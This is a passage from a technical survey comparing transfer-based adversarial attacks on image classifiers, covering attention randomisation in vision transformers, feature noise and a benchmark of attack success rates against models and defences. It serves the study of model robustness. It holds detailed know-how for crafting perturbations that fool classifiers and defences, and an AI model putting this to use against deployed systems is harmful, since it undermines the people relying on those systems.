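The pattern differs between transformers. In DeiT-B, which has the same twelve-block layout, leaving out the first block reduced attack success on convolutional victims the most, by 2.0 points, while leaving out either of the two deepest blocks reduced it by less than half a point. In CaiT-S, the deepest of the three chosen blocks mattered most. Ren and colleagues suggest starting at the first block, diversifying every third to fifth block, and then trying the neighbours of each. An attacker would need stand-in victim models for that search.

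Methods that alter only the gradient behave differently. When Ren and colleagues restricted token gradient regularisation to FPR's five blocks, its transfer to convolutional networks fell from 76.2% to 60.7%. The paper that introduced token gradient regularisation reports that the variance of the gradient grows as it passes back through the network, which may be why the method needs to act in every block.

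### Using the spare capacity of a transformer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, group several random changes under the idea that a transformer does more computation than it needs. ViT's accuracy stayed stable when they removed up to half of the tokens or attention weights, and fell only gradually when they removed heads or feed-forward units. An attacker can therefore vary these parts without ruining the classification.

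One change is meant to make the attention sparser by multiplying the scores by a random mask of zeros and ones before the softmax. As the masked share grew from 10% to 90%, transfer rose and then fell, and the peak depended on the victim. Success on the surrogate stayed high up to a masked share of 40%. As printed, the formula does not remove the masked weights, because a score of zero still contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax. Before normalization, masking lowers the weight of a token with a score of 3 from about 20 to 1 and raises the weight of a token with a score of −3 from 0.05 to 1. The mask therefore flattens parts of the attention map, much as FPR's second softmax does.

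Another change permutes the attention maps among the heads, so a head may apply another head's map to its own values. Every map still comes from the current image. Transfer generally improved as Liu and colleagues permuted more heads in more blocks, though permuting all the heads in half of the blocks was too much.

They also append some of the clean image's tokens to the adversarial image's tokens at each block. The clean tokens stay separate and affect the others through attention, whereas DHF and CFM blend clean features into the adversarial ones. Adding about 30% to 40% worked best, and larger shares brought little further gain or a slight loss.

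In the feed-forward part, Liu and colleagues average several copies of the same network with different units dropped, and call the copies ghost experts:

$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{e=1}^{q}\mathrm{FFN}_{\theta_e}(z), \qquad q \sim U(1,E).$$

Transfer improved as they raised the maximum number of copies $E$ from one to five, and a drop rate of 30% was best throughout. If the masks $m_e$ apply to the hidden units $h$, a short calculation shows what the copies do. The last layer is linear with weights $W$, so

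$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{e} W(m_e\odot h) = W\Big(\Big(\frac{1}{q}\sum_e m_e\Big)\odot h\Big).$$

Averaging the copies is therefore the same as multiplying each hidden unit by one random factor, which varies less as $q$ grows. With the usual rescaling, a drop rate of 30% gives that factor a standard deviation of 0.65 for one copy and 0.29 for five. This reduction in noise would explain why higher drop rates needed more copies. The rates are still far above the 0.6% to 1.2% that Ghost Networks used for the Inception networks. Liu and colleagues drop units only within the feed-forward parts, and the residual connections carry the tokens around those parts.

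The remaining part of the attack adds extra tokens, which start out random and are then trained to make the surrogate harder to attack. Without them, the average success rate, which includes the surrogate itself, was 54.1%. It was 68.3% with 400 tokens trained for each image and 69.8% with 400 shared tokens, trained once for all images. With ten shared tokens, it fell to 21.9%. Four hundred tokens are twice as many as the image provides, so this part adds a lot of computation.

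The full attack learns a probability for each operation at each block, rewarding choices that raise the surrogate's loss. These learned probabilities could have shown which operations suit which depth, but Liu and colleagues do not report them or any other result by block. Their printed overall averages include the surrogate in some rows and leave it out in others. Recalculating from the individual victims, without the hybrid Visformer-S, gives these transfer rates in per cent:

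| Surrogate | Victims | MI-FGSM | FPR | PGN | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Four convolutional networks | 49.5 | 59.9 | 73.3 | 84.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | PiT-B and Swin-T | 47.7 | 63.6 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| PiT-B | Four convolutional networks | 48.3 | 69.7 | 75.1 | 88.1 |
| PiT-B | ViT-B/16 and Swin-T | 37.3 | 57.4 | 74.2 | 83.8 |
| Swin-T | Four convolutional networks | 39.6 | not tested | 83.7 | 89.1 |
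| Swin-T | ViT-B/16 and PiT-B | 24.2 | not tested | 80.6 | 86.9 |

The full attack performed best in every row, for both types of victim. It combines random changes with trained tokens, and Liu and colleagues do not remove its parts one at a time, so it is unknown how much of the advantage comes from randomness. PGN, which samples images near the current one in pixel space, came second in every row and clearly beat FPR.

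FPR scores much lower in Liu and colleagues' tests than in Ren and colleagues' own. For attacks transferred from ViT-B/16, Ren and colleagues report 88.5% on Swin-T and 87.6% on VGG-16, while Liu and colleagues report 71.0% and 66.6%. Their MI-FGSM results match to within about a point on both victims, so a different choice of images can hardly be the reason. The difference must lie in how each group ran FPR. FPR is sensitive to the choice of blocks, so choosing different ones could be enough to explain the gap.

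### Tokens that grow alike

Attention averages over tokens, which tends to make them more similar. For example, if two tokens have values 1 and 3, and attention weights each token's own value by 0.75 and the other's by 0.25, the results are 1.5 and 2.5. The mean stays at 2, but the difference falls from 100% of the mean to 50%. The residual connection then adds the original values, giving 2.5 and 5.5, which raises the difference to 75% of the mean.

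Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, build an attack on this tendency, which they call feature collapse. They measure the diversity of the tokens $z$ by their distance from their mean $\bar z$,

$$r(z) = \|z - \mathbf{1}\bar z^{\top}\|_F ,$$

and search for pixels that reduce it in chosen blocks, without using a label. To choose the blocks, they compared the features at different depths of a distilled DeiT-B on 50 images and found three groups of similar layers. They attack the middle group, the sixth to tenth blocks. In their view, earlier features do not yet contain enough information to classify the image, and the last ones are too specific to the network.

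How much the diversity attack improved on MI-FGSM depended on the type of victim model. With the large ViT-L/16 as the surrogate, it raised the share of images that fooled the transformer CaiT-S from 37.7% to 55.6%, but the share that fooled ResNet-50 rose only from 35.0% to 37.3%.

Feature collapse gives a reason to expect that the effect of random attention maps depends on depth. Write the values as a part shared by all tokens plus the differences $R$ between them. Every row of an attention map adds up to 1, so the shared part passes through any map unchanged, and replacing $A$ with $A'$ changes the output by

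$$(A' - A)\,R .$$

If the tokens at some depth were identical, $R$ would be zero and scrambling the map would do nothing in the forward pass. Random maps should therefore have a milder effect in the blocks where the tokens are most alike. The small contribution of the tenth block in ViT-B/16 fits this, but the larger contribution of the twelfth does not, and neither does CaiT-S. A mild effect may also help or hurt the attack, depending on how much disturbance the block can tolerate.

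Collapse has two opposite consequences for Gaussian noise on the tokens. Attention averages away the differences that independent noise creates between tokens. With equal weights over 197 tokens, the noise's standard deviation falls by a factor of about 14. But when the tokens' own differences are small, the same noise is larger relative to them, so it may hide more of what distinguishes one patch from another.

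The deepest blocks also differ from those of a convolutional network in how their output is used. ResNet-50 averages all the positions in its last feature map, while ViT-B/16 predicts the label from a single class token. Noise added to the patch tokens after the last block therefore has no effect, and noise added to them just before that block can affect the prediction only through attention, which shrinks the noise by averaging over tokens. Noise on the class token does not shrink in this way, because the residual connection carries it past the attention step.

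### Gaussian noise, block by block

The second FAUG sweep by Wang and colleagues appears to be the only experiment that adds plain Gaussian noise at different blocks of a standard vision transformer and measures transfer. Transfer varied fairly little between blocks of ViT-B/16, which is not surprising, since even noise at the best block gained little over MI-FGSM. Diversifying the attention maps in the same architecture had much larger effects, raising or lowering transfer depending on the blocks.

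Early noise was harmful in the hybrid Visformer-S but need not be in other transformers. Swin-B did best with early noise, and the first two blocks of ViT-B/16 were among the most useful places to randomise attention.

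## Pixel and feature methods on one benchmark

The transfer rates quoted so far come from papers that used different images, victim models and settings. Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark reruns more than a hundred attacks under common settings, making it the most direct comparison of pixel and feature methods to date.

### The common settings

Wang and colleagues normally craft the adversarial images on ResNet-50 and test them on three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3), three transformers (ViT, PiT and Swin), the hybrid Visformer and five defences. One defence (AT) is a network trained on adversarial images. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to clean the image before it is classified.

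Every untargeted attack runs on the same 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. Attacks that transform the image, alter the surrogate or change the objective use MI-FGSM's update unless they come with their own. These are the average success rates in per cent over all 13 models and defences:

| Attack | What it changes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 38.3 |
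| FAUG | Adds noise to features | 49.2 |
| DHF | Mixes features with clean ones | 49.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | Adds noise to pixels | 52.7 |
| P2FA | Moves features on purpose | 69.3 |
| PGN | Adds noise to pixels | 70.6 |
| MEF | Adds noise to pixels | 77.5 |
| OPS | Adds noise to pixels and transforms the image | 91.2 |

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PGN, which searches for images around which the loss is high and flat. The attacker computes the gradient at each of 20 random neighbours, moves slightly against it, computes a second gradient at the new point and averages the two.

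MEF also seeks a high loss throughout the neighbourhood, but it first uses earlier gradients to shift each random neighbour to where the attack is probably weaker. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version, which reuses old gradients for the shift and so needs no extra ones.

In OPS, the attacker adds pixel noise of various strengths, applies randomly chosen transformations such as resizing, and averages the resulting gradients. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents these changes as a way of sampling models similar to the surrogate. Giving a network the noisy input $x+\xi$ instead of $x$ makes it a slightly different function of $x$, as adding feature noise does.

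MEF, PGN and OPS all sample more widely than VMI-FGSM. Their published settings go up to 2ε for MEF and 3ε for PGN and OPS, compared with 1.5ε for VMI-FGSM.

### What the averages hide

The averages include ResNet-50 itself, which nearly every attack fools almost every time. Excluding it lowers MI-FGSM's average to 33.1% but OPS's only to 90.4%. Of the two methods that randomise features, it also moves FAUG (45.4%) ahead of DHF (45.2%), because FAUG fooled ResNet-50 on only 95.1% of images.

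In its developers' tests, FAUG fooled ResNet-50 every time and gained 6 points over MI-FGSM on seven undefended victim models. In the benchmark, it gains almost 16 points on a different set of seven. The gain may be larger because Wang and colleagues used stronger noise or a different version of ResNet-50. They recommend the newer public weights, which were trained with heavier data augmentation, and the same σ could give a different relative noise strength in a network with those weights.

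The success rate also counts images that a victim would misclassify without any attack. This matters most for the AT defence, where such images probably make up much of the score. No untargeted attack scores below 38% on AT, and MI-FGSM (40.6%) barely differs from I-FGSM (39.7%), although their transfer to ordinary networks differs greatly.

Averaging the individual results by type of victim, without the surrogate, gives these success rates in per cent. The gradient counts come from the original methods, because Wang and colleagues do not report costs:

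| Attack | Gradients per step | Three convolutional networks | Three transformers and Visformer | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| FAUG | 1 | 64.1 | 39.6 | 38.9 |
| DHF | Apparently 1 | 65.4 | 40.5 | 36.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| P2FA | Not reported | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 |
| PGN | 40 | 86.8 | 67.3 | 57.8 |
| MEF | 20 | 93.6 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
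| OPS | 26 by default | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 |

P2FA beats PGN on undefended networks and has a lower overall average only because of its results against defences. The largest gap is on DiffPure, where P2FA succeeds on 22.2% of images and PGN on 44.5%. Among the transformers, P2FA leads by about nine points on both Visformer and Swin, while PGN leads by six on ViT and four on PiT. This may be because P2FA changes the features of a convolutional surrogate, and Visformer and Swin, like convolutional networks, combine mostly local information in their early layers. Four victim models are too few to establish this.

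VMI-FGSM and FAUG are about equal on the convolutional victim models, and VMI-FGSM leads by seven points on the transformers and Visformer. VMI-FGSM also leads by two points on the defences, almost entirely because of HGD. On the other four defences, the two attacks are within two points of each other.

The benchmark's scores don't measure how visible the changes to an image are, and this varies between attacks even with the same pixel budget. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) compares attacks on a sample image at 16/255. The image from PGD, a basic iterative attack, looks clean but transfers poorly, while those from MEF and OPS have visible artefacts. The paper argues that a different optimisation procedure can reduce the visible damage from strong transfer attacks without sacrificing transfer.

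### Gain and cost

Excluding the surrogate model from the averages, FAUG scores 12.3 points higher than MI-FGSM, and VMI-FGSM scores 15.7 points higher than MI-FGSM. If the benchmark followed the published methods, feature noise achieves about 78% of VMI-FGSM's gain with one twenty-first as many gradients.

Attackers can also randomise the image while computing only one gradient per step. DIM, the version of DI-FGSM with momentum, does this by randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient. It averages 45.6% excluding the surrogate, against 45.4% for FAUG and 45.2% for DHF. The three methods are within two percentage points of one another on each type of victim. At one gradient per step, the benchmark shows no meaningful difference between randomising the image and randomising the features.

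DEM, a successor to DIM, averages the gradients of several copies resized by different factors, and its average excluding the surrogate is 65.5%. The benchmark has no version of FAUG that averages gradients over several draws of feature noise at each step, so feature noise lacks an advantage that most of the strong pixel attacks have.

Extra gradients do not help every attack equally. Guo and colleagues ran several attacks with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, keeping the baselines at their published settings. Over seven undefended victims, their results average as follows in per cent:

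| Attack | Gradients per step | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 56.8 |
| PGN | 40 | 62.0 |
| Earlier version of MEF | 20 | 71.1 |
| OPS, 5 draws of noise and 5 transformations | 26 | 81.1 |
| OPS, 10 of each | 101 | 88.1 |
| OPS, 30 of each | 901 | 91.3 |

OPS applies every chosen transformation to every noisy copy and adds the gradient at the unaltered image, so five transformations and five noisy copies give 26 gradients. With these settings, it beats VMI-FGSM by 24 points using nearly the same amount of computation, and it beats PGN using less. The choice of samples evidently matters more than their number in this range. Going from 26 to 101 gradients adds seven points, and the next 800 add only three.

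Even so, Guo and colleagues found that DIM and DEM did better than OPS for the same running time when OPS used few samples. They explain that a small sample often misses the resizing operations, which are more effective than most others.

The benchmark may have run OPS at one of its compute-heavy settings, with far more than 26 gradients per step, to get the score of 91.2%. In Guo and colleagues' tests on ViT, OPS beat L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to combine, by 7.1 points with 26 gradients per step and by 24.7 points with 901. In the benchmark, OPS leads L2T by 27.4 points. This is only indirect evidence because the surrogate models differ.

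### Rows that need care

Wang and colleagues advise against comparing attacks across categories, because an attacker can combine methods from different categories. FAUG and DHF are categorized as altering the surrogate, P2FA as changing the objective, OPS as transforming the image, and the other four as changing the gradient computation. An attacker could, for example, use OPS on a surrogate with feature noise, but the separate scores do not show how much the gains would overlap.

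The benchmark also doesn't test feature noise in a transformer, since it runs FAUG only on ResNet-50 and uses transformers only as victims for that attack. Attacks designed for transformers use ViT as the surrogate, and FPR, which randomises attention maps, averages 62.1% there. But the benchmark gives no MI-FGSM result with ViT as the surrogate, so the gain from randomising attention is unknown. Results from one surrogate may not hold for another. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), an earlier benchmark of more than 30 attacks, lists choosing surrogates and victims sensibly among its lessons.

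According to its caption, the table that includes Ghost Networks reports attacks that used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together. An ordinary attack on these four networks fools each of them on more than 99% of images. Ghost Networks fools ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images but the other three on only 77.4%, 70.6% and 51.6%, as one would expect if ResNet-50 were the only surrogate.

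Wang and colleagues conclude that Ghost Networks does worse than other ensemble methods because its altered networks are too similar to one another. If it had only one original network to alter, the comparison with four-network ensembles is unfair. The Ghost Networks row may also contain a misprint. Its success rate is 41.5% on Visformer but 9.9% on Swin, whereas MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, FAUG and DHF each have success rates on these two victim models that are within about two points of each other. If the Swin figure should be 39.9%, the printed average of 43.9% would rise to 46.2%.

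Targeted attacks give a different ranking. Wang and colleagues ran these for 300 iterations and did not include FAUG. CFM, which mixes in clean features, and OPS both average just under 38%, but on the seven undefended victims CFM reaches 47.6% and OPS only 23.7%. OPS averages 47.9% on the defended models, about twice its result on the undefended ones, which is odd, so the OPS row may also contain an error. L2T, which transforms the image, does best on the undefended victims, at 77.6%.

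### Pixels, features and the missing experiment

OPS, a pixel attack, has the highest untargeted scores in the benchmark. It combines noise with image transformations and many gradients per step, so its scores do not show that random noise works better on pixels than on features. P2FA, a feature attack, approaches PGN without relying on random feature noise. DRA, the strongest attack in FAUG's category, fine-tunes the surrogate beforehand and averages 86.4%, so improving the surrogate can matter more than adding noise to it.

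An experiment could isolate the effect of the noise's location by adding the same kind of noise at different depths of the network, with the pixels as depth zero. It would need at least one convolutional surrogate and one standard transformer. As in the test of relative strength suggested earlier, σ would be proportional to how far plain MI-FGSM moves the values at each depth. The experiment could try multiples of 0.5, 1 and 2, and choose the best for each depth on separate images and networks.

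The benchmark should test two kinds of feature noise, one drawn independently for each value and one with the correlations that pixel noise produces at the same layer. Otherwise, a difference between pixel and feature methods could come from how the noise is correlated rather than where it is added. Repeating the runs with new noise would show whether small differences are real.

Equal computation is harder to define than it looks, because several draws of feature noise can share part of the work. Write $a = F_l(x_t)$ for the current activations, $A_t$ for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels, and $K$ for the loss as a function of the activations. The average gradient over $m$ draws is

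$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} A_t^{\top}\nabla K(a+\eta_i) \;=\; A_t^{\top}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla K(a+\eta_i)\right].$$

The noise does not affect the layers before $l$, so the attacker runs them forward and backward only once for all $m$ draws. The remaining layers run $m$ times. With noise after the sixth of ViT-B/16's twelve blocks, 20 draws take about as much computation as 10.5 full gradients, while 20 noisy copies of the image take as much as 20. With the computation needed for those 20 copies, the attacker could average over about 39 draws after the sixth block.

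A fair comparison would therefore fix the total computation rather than the number of draws, and repeat the test at several totals. The smallest total could be one gradient per step, where DIM and FAUG perform about the same on the benchmark. The largest should be high enough that more draws no longer help at any depth.
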